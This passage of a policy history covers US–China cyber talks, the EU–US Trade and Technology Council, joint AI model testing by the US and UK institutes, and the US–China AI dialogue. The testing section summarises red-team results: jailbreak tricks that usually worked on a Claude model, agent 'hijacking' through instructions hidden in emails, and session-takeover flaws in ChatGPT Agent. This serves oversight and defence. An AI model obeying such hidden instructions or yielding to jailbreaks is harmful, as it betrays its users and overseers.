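Outsiders cannot easily find out what work is done under the agreement, because the governments publish much more about the agreement itself. The Department of Energy's *Protocol Extending the Agreement*, a public record of an earlier extension, gives the signatories and a general statement of purpose but does not list projects. American agencies, including the CIA, once had to report to Congress every two years on how the cooperation affected China's economy and military, but Congress repealed that requirement in 2016. The Congressional Research Service has suggested restoring it and making the State Department hand over all the sub-agreements.

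The renewed agreement will lapse in August 2029 unless both governments renew it again (McKenzie 2025, *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*).

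## US–China cyber talks, 2013 to 2018

The patent disputes under the science agreement concerned knowledge that Americans had chosen to share. By 2013 the US government was more worried about what Chinese hackers were stealing from American companies. Over the next five years the two governments opened three channels to discuss hacking, but none kept meeting for much longer than a year.

### The working group and the indictments

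In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant, later part of FireEye, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Beijing called the accusation unfounded. American officials had complained about such theft for years, but FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) argues that the publicity gave them the political support to confront China openly. In April Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US–China working group on cyber issues, which first met in Washington that July.

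By then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about America's own hacking. American officials replied that all governments spy for national security, and that stealing designs to help companies was different. China denied stealing trade secrets and accused the Americans of hypocrisy. The working group produced no public agreement on the question.

On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking a labour union and companies in the nuclear, solar and metals industries. The United States had never before charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. China suspended the working group the same day, saying Washington was not sincere about dialogue. None of the five has stood trial.

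### The threat of sanctions

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of foreign hackers and their supporters. By late August American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, about a week before Xi Jinping was due in Washington on a state visit, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

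The threat of sanctions helped to start new talks after the indictments had ended the earlier ones, probably because China could still avoid the sanctions. Prosecutors had already named the five officers, and no concession in the working group would erase the charges. Obama had not yet imposed any sanctions, so Beijing could hope that an agreement would spare it both the sanctions and the embarrassment of receiving them just before a state visit. It could also promise good conduct in future without admitting anything about the past, which the Soviets could not do over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

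But the indictments may also have contributed to the later agreement. They showed that Washington would act on its accusations, which many Americans had doubted, and so made the threat of sanctions more credible.

### What the presidents promised

The two governments announced the results on 25 September 2015. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit lists four sets of commitments on cyber issues:

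- Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. It would cooperate with requests to investigate crimes and collect electronic evidence, as far as its own laws allowed.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" if the aim was to give companies or industries a competitive edge. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information.
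- They would work on international norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Ministers would hold a dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, with a hotline for problems that arose in handling requests.

The promise on theft applied only when the aim was to help a company compete. It did not prohibit spying on governments, such as the theft of personnel records on some 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which the Americans had discovered earlier that year. Nor did it prohibit stealing the design of a fighter aircraft solely for the Chinese air force. The word "knowingly" allowed a government to tolerate hackers it did not direct. The text also did not cover breaking into a power grid and waiting there in case of war.

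The two governments also did not agree on how to judge a suspected breach. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the United States might not want to prove Chinese responsibility because doing so could expose its intelligence sources. It also notes that Washington remained free to act against Chinese companies that had already profited from theft.

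The two governments made their promises in parallel statements rather than a signed treaty. According to USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation*, the Chinese list included a sentence that companies should not use illegal methods to exploit their technology and commercial advantages. That sentence, which could apply as easily to American technology companies as to Chinese ones, does not appear in the American list of cyber commitments. McConnell, in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, judged that the agreements broke "no new policy ground" but gave the two sides a framework for practical steps.

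### Three rounds on cybercrime

The first dialogue took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, a state councillor, led the Chinese. They agreed on guidelines for what information a request should include and how soon the other side should answer, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Investigators cannot do much with a request that lacks the necessary technical details, and electronic evidence may disappear while they wait for more.

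The delegations came from justice, police, diplomatic and intelligence agencies. China's included the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. The published list of participants does not mention the army, to which the officers charged in 2014 belonged. The dialogue was therefore better suited to helping police catch criminals than to restraining military hackers.

A government that receives a request for help also controls the investigation. After the first meeting, Chinese state media reported that criminals, not the state, had stolen the American personnel records. American officials had suspected Chinese intelligence, and Beijing published no evidence that would let outsiders check its conclusion.

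At the second round, in Beijing in June 2016, the two sides settled the procedures for the hotline and planned to test it by September. In April they had held a joint exercise, working through hypothetical incidents to learn which agency in each country would do what. They also agreed to share samples of malicious software regularly and to draw up a plan against email scams aimed at businesses, as the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) reports.

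The hotline was in service by the third round, held in Washington on 7 December 2016. The two sides were also keeping a joint status report on their cases and promised to tell each other whether the information they shared had been useful. Both repeated the 2015 promise on commercial theft. They recommended meeting once a year, instead of twice as the presidents had agreed. These details come from the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), an agreed summary that omits the number of requests, answers, arrests and hotline calls. Guo said the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). The two governments did not publish the status report, which might have let outsiders judge that claim.

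The cybercrime hotline had a narrower purpose than the US–Russian voice line of 2013. Officials were to use it when a request for help ran into difficulty, such as when a request for evidence went unanswered, and it was not designed for a military crisis.

### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on whether Chinese hacking declined comes from FireEye's study of June 2016. The company reviewed what 72 groups had done since early 2013. It suspected these groups of working from China or for Chinese state interests, based on clues such as their tools, targets, working hours and software language settings. Its information came from investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service for customers, and its security products.

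FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262, of which 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Its monthly chart shows more than 70 active at once in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

The decline in Chinese cyberattacks began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the presidents' agreement. Attacks fell further in the weeks before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with the company's conclusions.

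The count is a rough measure of whether China kept its promise. It covers all break-ins, including ordinary espionage that the promise allowed and intrusions that may not have led to theft. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four companies connected with semiconductors, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Such software has civilian and military uses, so even a confirmed theft would not have shown whether China had broken its promise.

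FireEye could also see only part of the activity, mostly where it had customers. The blog emptywheel objected that the company gave little detail about where the decline had occurred, and that the numbers might rise as victims discovered older break-ins. Late discovery is a serious problem for the early 2016 figures but a smaller one for those from late 2014, because victims had already had more than a year to notice those break-ins. Some hackers stay hidden longer, but late discoveries alone probably cannot account for a fall of this size.

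### Why did the break-ins decline?

The 2015 agreement cannot have caused a decline that started in 2014, but it may have helped to keep the numbers low. In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). They were judging China's conduct over nine months when Beijing had good reason to be careful.

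American pressure fits the dates better. The number of active break-ins was still above 70 in the month before the indictments and started falling soon afterwards. The threat of sanctions came too late to explain the start of the decline, but it could explain the further drop before Xi's visit. FireEye gives some credit to the public exposure of Chinese hackers, but it had an interest in doing so because a company it owned had published the best-known exposure.

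Changes inside China are another possible explanation for the decline in cyber theft. Xi had been fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing their cyber units under tighter central control. Officers who used military resources to steal for themselves or for favoured companies would have had to stop. Xi took charge of a new central group on internet security in February 2014, which fits the timing. But China announced the military reorganization that put cyber operations under a single new force only on 31 December 2015, after much of the decline.

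Some groups may have switched to other targets. Reuters (2016) quoted Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, who had seen new espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group had apparently ended a series of attacks on American energy companies and turned to Russian government and diplomatic targets. FireEye's list of affected countries does not include Russia, so its count would not have shown a shift to Russian targets.

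Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test, because well-hidden intrusions go uncounted. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods. One group used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 while attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, which shows that publicity can lead hackers to hide better as well as persuade their government to restrain them.

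On this evidence, American pressure and Xi's reforms probably both contributed to the decline from 2014, and the agreement mattered mostly because it prolonged that decline. It is impossible to say how much of the apparent decline was concealment, but evidence that emerged in 2018 makes concealment look more important than it did in 2016.

### The successor dialogue and the findings of 2018

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in April 2017, they made the cybercrime talks part of a new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke and Guo Shengkun held the first round on 4 October. Cybercrime was now one of four subjects, with drugs, fugitives and the return of people the United States wanted to deport. The two sides reaffirmed the 2015 promises and said they would keep the hotline, according to the Department of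 Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*. They hoped for enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018".

The two governments held no second round. Neither announced that the dialogue was over or publicly explained why it stopped. By then Washington was pursuing its complaint about cyber theft in other ways. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative listed the theft among the Chinese practices that justified new tariffs, and in November reported that the theft was continuing. That month Sessions, who had co-chaired the 2017 meeting, said China had obviously not kept its 2015 commitment.

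On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security, whose officials had attended the first cybercrime dialogue. Prosecutors said the men's group had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and, from about 2014, had also broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems. One such break-in could give hackers access to many clients, so counting break-ins would understate the harm. China denied the charges, and neither man has stood trial.

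The administration that issued the trade findings was making a case for tariffs, and the indictment's allegations are unproven. But if the prosecutors are right, one of the most ambitious Chinese campaigns continued throughout the period when FireEye's numbers were falling. Some of the theft that Washington condemned in 2018 may therefore have been older activity that investigators had only recently understood, rather than a return to hacking after a pause.

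The 2014 charges had broken off a working dialogue. By the time of the new charges, the talks had already lapsed, and the charges did not revive them. In 2015 China could hope to avoid sanctions by making a promise. By late 2018 the United States had already imposed tariffs and was accusing China of breaking that promise.

### Is there a cyber channel in 2026?

The two governments have no publicly known standing dialogue on cyber issues, and neither has said whether anyone still answers the cybercrime hotline. They have held at least one secret meeting. SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025) reports that an American delegation led by Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, met Chinese officials in Geneva for half a day in December 2024.

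The Americans wanted to discuss Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers had broken into American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. A Chinese official linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the remark was "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took it as a tacit admission. Beijing had always publicly denied involvement. If they were right, the private setting let a Chinese official give a warning that his government would not give openly. The meeting became public four months later, when people familiar with it talked to the newspaper.

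American commentators have mostly called for more pressure. CNAS's *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025) says critically that official accounts of presidential meetings in 2021 and 2023 did not mention hacking, and that Trump appeared not to raise it with Xi in 2025. It argues that this silence signals to Beijing that Washington accepts the intrusions. That worry is reasonable, although an official account may omit a complaint that a president made in private.

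Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, wants the United States to declare that it will not tolerate hackers in systems with no espionage value, such as waterworks, whatever their intentions. This rule would avoid the argument about intent that weakened the 2015 promise. She would enforce it with penalties that Washington could easily impose and remove, to give China an incentive to change course. Responsible Statecraft's *Risks are higher than ever for US-China cyber war* places more emphasis on a dialogue for managing crises.

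China has been willing to hold such talks with other governments. In January 2026 British and Chinese security officials set up a forum to discuss cyberattacks and prevent escalation, according to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). The agreement was not public, and Bloomberg learned of it from unnamed sources.

China's list of results from its September 2026 summit with the United States includes a channel for AI incidents but no cyber dialogue. China also reported, according to Xinhua, that Chinese and American police had worked together on drug cases and caught dozens of suspects. The 2017 dialogue covered both drugs and hacking, but only the cooperation on drugs has visibly recovered.

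Two weeks after the summit, the US Justice Department said it had seized seven internet domains that helped Chinese hackers scan and break into infrastructure, according to China Daily's *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of double standards and called for "equal-footed dialogue and consultation", as quoted in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026). She did not propose a meeting or mention the hotline.

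## Dialogues between allies: the EU–US Trade and Technology Council and the US–UK AI institutes

American and Chinese officials discussing hacking had to assume that anything they disclosed might help the other side attack, but allies have less to fear from speaking frankly. In the 2020s the United States set up a broad technology council with the European Union (EU) and a much narrower partnership with Britain on testing AI. Officials in both shared information that rivals would have withheld, but they still had to contend with trade disputes and changes of government.

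### The Council and its ten working groups

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), proposed a Trade and Technology Council in December 2020, shortly after Joe Biden won the US presidency. The council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. The US Secretaries of State and Commerce and the US Trade Representative led the American side, and Commission vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis led the European side. The *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (White House, 2021) assigned tasks to ten working groups.

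| Working group | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Technology standards | Coordinate on technical standards for AI and other new technologies |
| 2. Climate and clean technology | Encourage trade in clean technology and study ways to measure the emissions behind traded goods |
| 3. Secure supply chains | Find weak points in the supply of clean energy equipment, medicines, critical materials and computer chips |
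| 4. Communications security | Protect mobile networks, undersea cables, data centres and cloud services |
| 5. Data and online platforms | Compare rules on harmful content, researchers' access to data and the power of large platforms |
| 6. Misuse of technology | Counter unlawful surveillance, internet shutdowns and disinformation |
| 7. Export controls | Compare risk assessments and licensing practice for goods with military uses |
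| 8. Investment screening | Exchange information on foreign investments that may threaten security |
| 9. Small businesses | Help small companies use digital tools |
| 10. Global trade challenges | Respond to state-directed trade practices, avoid new trade barriers and protect workers' rights |

The ministers agreed that the Council's work would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side. The Council could therefore compare laws and suggest common approaches, but could not oblige either government to change a law. It was not a trade negotiation, so it produced no treaty for legislators to approve.

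The Trade and Technology Council's ministers met six times in two and a half years, alternating between the United States and Europe, while the working groups kept in touch between meetings. *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that the regular meetings gave busy politicians a rare chance to discuss strategy and build personal trust.

### Chips, sanctions and definitions

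The Council's most important work concerned Russia. When Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and European officials had to decide quickly which exports to stop, and the Council's export control group had been working for five months. The two sides then told each other which export licences they had granted or refused. This matters because a supplier refused a licence in one place may try to send the same goods from another. They also maintained a common list of the items they most wanted to keep from Russia and set up a platform for sharing licensing information. These details come from USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the agreed account of the last ministerial meeting, held in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

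The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) credits the Council with a key role in this coordination. That is credible, but the two sides would surely have coordinated sanctions without it, since they agreed on the aim and already had an export control dialogue. The Council probably made the work faster and more consistent.

In May 2023 the two sides announced an early warning arrangement for shortages of computer chips. Later that year China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and the Americans and Europeans activated the arrangement. In Leuven they said it had helped them monitor the two markets and that they intended to extend it for three years. They gave no example of a shortage it had prevented, so outsiders can confirm that officials used it but not that it made a difference. They also intended to extend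 an arrangement to share information on public subsidies to chip makers. Each feared that the other might outbid it for new factories, and sharing figures was meant to discourage a subsidy race.

In December 2022, the EU and the US published a joint roadmap for developing common ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. They published agreed definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and later, after consulting outside groups, an updated list in Leuven. The definitions are public, so they are easier to check than most results of a standing dialogue. But they did not lead to common rules, and in 2024 the EU adopted a binding AI law, while the Biden administration relied largely on voluntary commitments by companies.

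Some of the smaller results were more practical. American and European officials helped establish international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles and supported secure communications projects in Costa Rica, Jamaica, Kenya and the Philippines.

### What the Council left unsettled

Belton and Gruenig (2025) found in *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* that the Council did much better on technology than on trade. Their two main examples of failure are steel and critical minerals.

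The steel dispute began when the first Trump administration imposed tariffs in 2018. The two sides wanted an arrangement that would remove tariffs between them, reward cleaner production and keep out subsidized metal from countries such as China, but the talks stalled. The Americans proposed tariffs that rose with the carbon emitted in making the metal, plus rules to exclude countries with state-backed overproduction. The Europeans objected that this would discriminate between trading partners, contrary to the world trade rules they defended. The United States also wanted relief from the EU's planned charge on carbon-intensive imports, although it had no national carbon price.

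The minerals talks began because a 2022 American law gave tax credits to buyers of electric cars but restricted where the materials could come from. The EU wanted European minerals to qualify. The talks stalled in October 2023 over American inspections of mines and processing plants.

The Congressional Research Service treats the steel and minerals negotiations as separate from the Council's work. That may be formally correct, but the same trade chiefs were responsible for both, and two years of regular meetings did not produce a compromise. A steel agreement, unlike a glossary, would have required one side to give up part of its trade or climate policy, and trust between ministers was not enough to bring that about.

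American companies also complained that the Trade and Technology Council had avoided difficult conversations about EU digital laws. The National Foreign Trade Council, a US business group, called this a "missed opportunity" (NFTC, 2024). The group was particularly unhappy with the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms and applies almost entirely to American companies.

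Critics also blamed the Council's design. Belton and Gruenig think it covered too many subjects with competing aims. AEI's *The Trade and Technology Council RIP* points to the number of senior chairs and describes meetings spent mostly on planning later ones. A smaller agenda might have produced quicker results, but probably not on steel, where each side understood the other's position well but disagreed with it.

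### Why it stopped meeting

The Leuven meeting was the last before European elections in June 2024 and the American presidential election in November. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, had already called it the "capstone" of the series. The two sides said they would spend the rest of the year asking companies and other outside groups about the Council's future. Eunews (2024) observed that the meeting took place amid concern about Donald Trump's possible return.

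The Council has not met at ministerial level since Trump won the 2024 election. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), predicted in March 2025 that the new administration would ignore the Council rather than abolish it, because so few people had heard of it. That is more or less what happened. The Council had no treaty or minimum number of meetings to keep it going, so nobody needed to end it formally.

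The two sides turned to bargaining over tariffs. They agreed a joint statement on trade in 2025, and the EU adopted the laws to carry out its tariff promises in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). American and European officials still talk, and on 30 November 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video to discuss transatlantic trade (Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026)). But these contacts do not replace ten groups of specialists working under a common plan.

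The alliance is also less secure than it was in 2021. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, traces much of the present distrust to the White House's failed attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an EU and NATO member. He finds that this has made cooperation harder even on AI governance and children's online safety, where American and European policies have been converging.

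### What outsiders could see

The Council published far more than any of the military channels. The Leuven statement alone runs to several thousand words. Only the fifth ministerial meeting, in Washington in January 2024, ended without a joint statement, and each side issued its own readout instead.

The long statement from Leuven obscured disagreements between the two sides. In it, they said they were "advancing negotiations toward a Critical Minerals Agreement", six months after those negotiations had stalled. The statement lists the Council's achievements in detail but does not explain why the steel talks had failed, so readers could learn much more about what officials had agreed than about what they still disputed.

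The ministers had promised in Pittsburgh to consult business, trade unions, academics and campaign groups. They held workshops and set up a website for comments, and in November 2022 Vestager and Dombrovskis took questions from outside groups for an hour, according to the European Commission (2022). In 2023 the Commission also published many submissions and position papers connected with the Council.

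Campaigners doubted that everyone had the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, published *Tech lobby eyes opportunities created by new EU-US Trade and Tech Council* on the eve of the Pittsburgh meeting, drawing on documents it had obtained from officials. Facebook wrote to Dombrovskis a week after von der Leyen proposed the Council. Five American business groups urged Biden to accept the proposal two days after his inauguration. Another group wanted the cooperation to be "industry-driven" and offered itself as a regular partner. American consumer groups complained that officials had mostly ignored them.

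The documents show that companies made requests early and often, but not that they got what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory feared that the Council would be used to weaken the EU's planned digital laws. The EU adopted those laws anyway, and three years later the NFTC complained that the Council had not even discussed them properly. Lobbyists may have influenced smaller decisions, which are harder to trace because the working groups did not routinely publish their agendas or minutes.

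Before the Trade and Technology Council's first meeting, a network of more than 70 European and American consumer organizations called for the publication of proposals, agendas, minutes and lists of participants. EUbusiness' *BEUC calls for transparency ahead of first EU-US Trade & Technology Council* reported that BEUC, the main European consumer organization, welcomed an early public briefing and wanted more.

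Elected representatives had little formal influence either. *The 'sidelining' of the European Parliament* (Fahey, 2023) points out that the parliament had no part in the Council, while lobbyists and think tanks seemed to have privileged access. Fahey also blames the parliament, because its members had asked few critical questions when they had the chance. Bernd Lange, who chaired the parliament's trade committee, wanted the parliament involved at every step of the minerals talks, according to European Interest's *Bernd Lange on TTC*. The US Congress had no formal role in approving the Council's results, and in 2024 a Senate committee was still waiting for a report on the Council.

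### A request for 78 documents

The journalist Wetzels tested the promise of openness under the EU's rules on access to documents. On 12 May 2023 Wetzels asked the Commission's competition department for its correspondence about the Council and its records of meetings (*Communication on the EU-US Trade & Technology Council*, 2023). The department found 78 documents and refused to release any. It argued that disclosure would reveal its preferences to the Americans, weaken its negotiating position and damage trust between the two sides.

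Wetzels appealed in July, arguing that the Commission had not shown any specific harm. He also noted that the Council had no end date, so a ban on releasing documents about "ongoing" talks might never expire. The Commission missed its deadline to reply, and in November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry.

The Commission eventually let the Ombudsman's staff see 50 documents, eight of which were already public. Many of the others dealt with meeting requests and attendance at events, and the staff found nothing about the Commission's negotiating position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution in the above case* (2024). The papers mostly showed outside groups trying to influence the Commission, a process it had promised to make fully transparent. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked the Commission to release as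 much as possible.

In June 2024, thirteen months after the request, the Commission adopted a new decision, and the website that hosts the correspondence lists the request as partially successful. The Ombudsman closed the case as solved that October. Vranken's *Meetings EU-US TTC* describes a separate request for records of the trade department's meetings with industry. That request produced dozens of files, including an American business group's paper on export controls.

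The competition department made the argument diplomats usually make for privacy, which would have been a good reason to withhold a draft negotiating position but was a poor one for withholding a lobbyist's request for a meeting. Privacy helped naval officers admit mistakes to each other, but here it mainly hid which private groups were talking to one side's officials. The public needed to know that, though the other government had no special need to.

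O'Reilly also looked at the Council as a whole. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes proposals to improve transparency of EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, she proposed that the Commission publish agendas before ministerial and working group meetings, seek more varied advice and explain how it used that advice. The Commission could have done all of this without publishing what negotiators said to each other.

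### The US–UK memorandum on AI

On 1 April 2024, three days before the Leuven meeting, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum on AI safety. It linked the two governments' AI Safety Institutes, announced the previous November. The institutes study what the most advanced AI models can do and how people might misuse them.

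The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, gives it a much narrower scope than the Council's. The two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and technical infrastructure;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model;
- work together on safety research and consider exchanging staff;
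- share information, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

Contracts matter because private companies own the models. Two navies can decide between themselves what to disclose about a near-collision, but an institute that tests an unreleased model must protect the company's secrets, even from an ally, unless the company agrees to share them. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and allowed for work with the British institute.

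### Two joint tests

The institutes soon went beyond the test they had promised, because they examined two models before the public could use them.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Subjects tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards against misuse | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
| Public release | October 2024 | December 2024 |
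| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |

The testers gave each model sets of tasks and compared its results with those of earlier models. One test used 40 public hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. On the Anthropic model, the testers also tried known tricks for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse, and the tricks usually worked.

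The institutes gave their findings to the companies before release and published their reports afterwards. The reports include scores, methods and warnings about the limits of the tests, which the institutes had little time to complete. The institutes did not publish the contents of their private tests, because developers could train later models on the answers and some of the biology might help someone do harm. They also did not say whether either model was safe to release, and they could not have stopped a release because the companies had given them access voluntarily.

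Even so, these are among the most checkable results that any standing dialogue has produced. Both models went on sale, so another researcher could run the public hacking exercises and compare the scores. Nobody outside the two navies could do that with a disputed manoeuvre at sea. The partners' trust in each other helped, but so did the subject, since a test score can be published without revealing how a model works. (Exchanging testing practice with China is harder, because a good test of dangerous abilities can also show a rival what to look for.)

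### New names and the 2025 technology deal

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasize crime and national security. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included testing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered an unnecessary burden on American companies. If Britain passed such a regulation, CAISI might have to oppose it while working with the British government's testers.

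The technical cooperation survived the change of administration. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, the American institute published work with British testers on "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The testers' existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against one agent, and their new ones 81 percent. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic described tests of their products by both renamed bodies. CAISI had found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

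The companies reported these results themselves and had an interest in showing that they responded quickly. By their account, the two institutes divided up the work more than they tested together, and the public saw less of the evidence than it had in the joint reports of 2024. But a fixed security flaw is a clearer benefit than most dialogues have produced.

On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time. In the memorandum, the governments supported the partnership between CAISI and the AI Security Institute, including staff exchanges and work on measurement.

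The governments also tied the deal to trade, expecting it to take effect alongside progress on a broader economic agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal, frustrated by slow talks on matters such as British food standards and a British tax on digital services. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said he hoped to resume work once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments. British officials said they were still talking to Washington.

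The United States held back useful technical work because of an unrelated dispute, as China did when it cancelled the maritime safety talks in 2022, though much less was at risk in the American case. The institutes' 2024 memorandum gives them some protection because the two governments signed it separately and did not make it conditional on trade.

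## The US–China dialogue on artificial intelligence

The American and British AI institutes could work together partly because they did the same job. The United States and China have never paired agencies in this way for their talks on AI. They met once in 2024, let the dialogue lapse for more than two years, and resumed it in 2026 through their trade negotiators.

### The Geneva meeting of 2024

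Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator.

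The two governments issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares their separate readouts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as controls on chip exports. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse. Both sides agreed that AI brings great opportunities and serious risks, but announced no project or rule.

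MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. They write that the discussion therefore drifted towards politics and trade. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, however, both sides relied on generalists. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an expert. Chhabra and Center specialized in technology policy, but neither came from an agency that tested AI models.

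### The nuclear statement and the lapse

The two governments agreed to hold a second round but did not do so before Biden left office. However, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) considers this the most significant advance of the period.

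The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems and analysis that inform that decision. It provides no way to check compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had already decided on this restraint for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. That may be why they could agree. The statement still has some value, because a diplomat can quote it to a government that seems to be moving away from it.

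The Geneva channel ended after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Asia Society analysis attributes this mainly to the lack of agencies with technical ability and authority behind the talks. The partnership between the American and British institutes, whose staff had both, continued under Trump. But Britain is an ally, and a simpler explanation is that the new administration had little interest in safety talks with China. According to Geopolitechs, it focused on chip exports and computing power instead.

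### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By July, 150 organizations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

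MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the revival of official talks. It gave each government a reason to talk, because China faced a new kind of hacking tool that it could not examine and American officials worried that criminals or terrorists would obtain something similar. In May, just after describing Mythos as a sudden jump in ability, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said the aim was to agree on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state groups.

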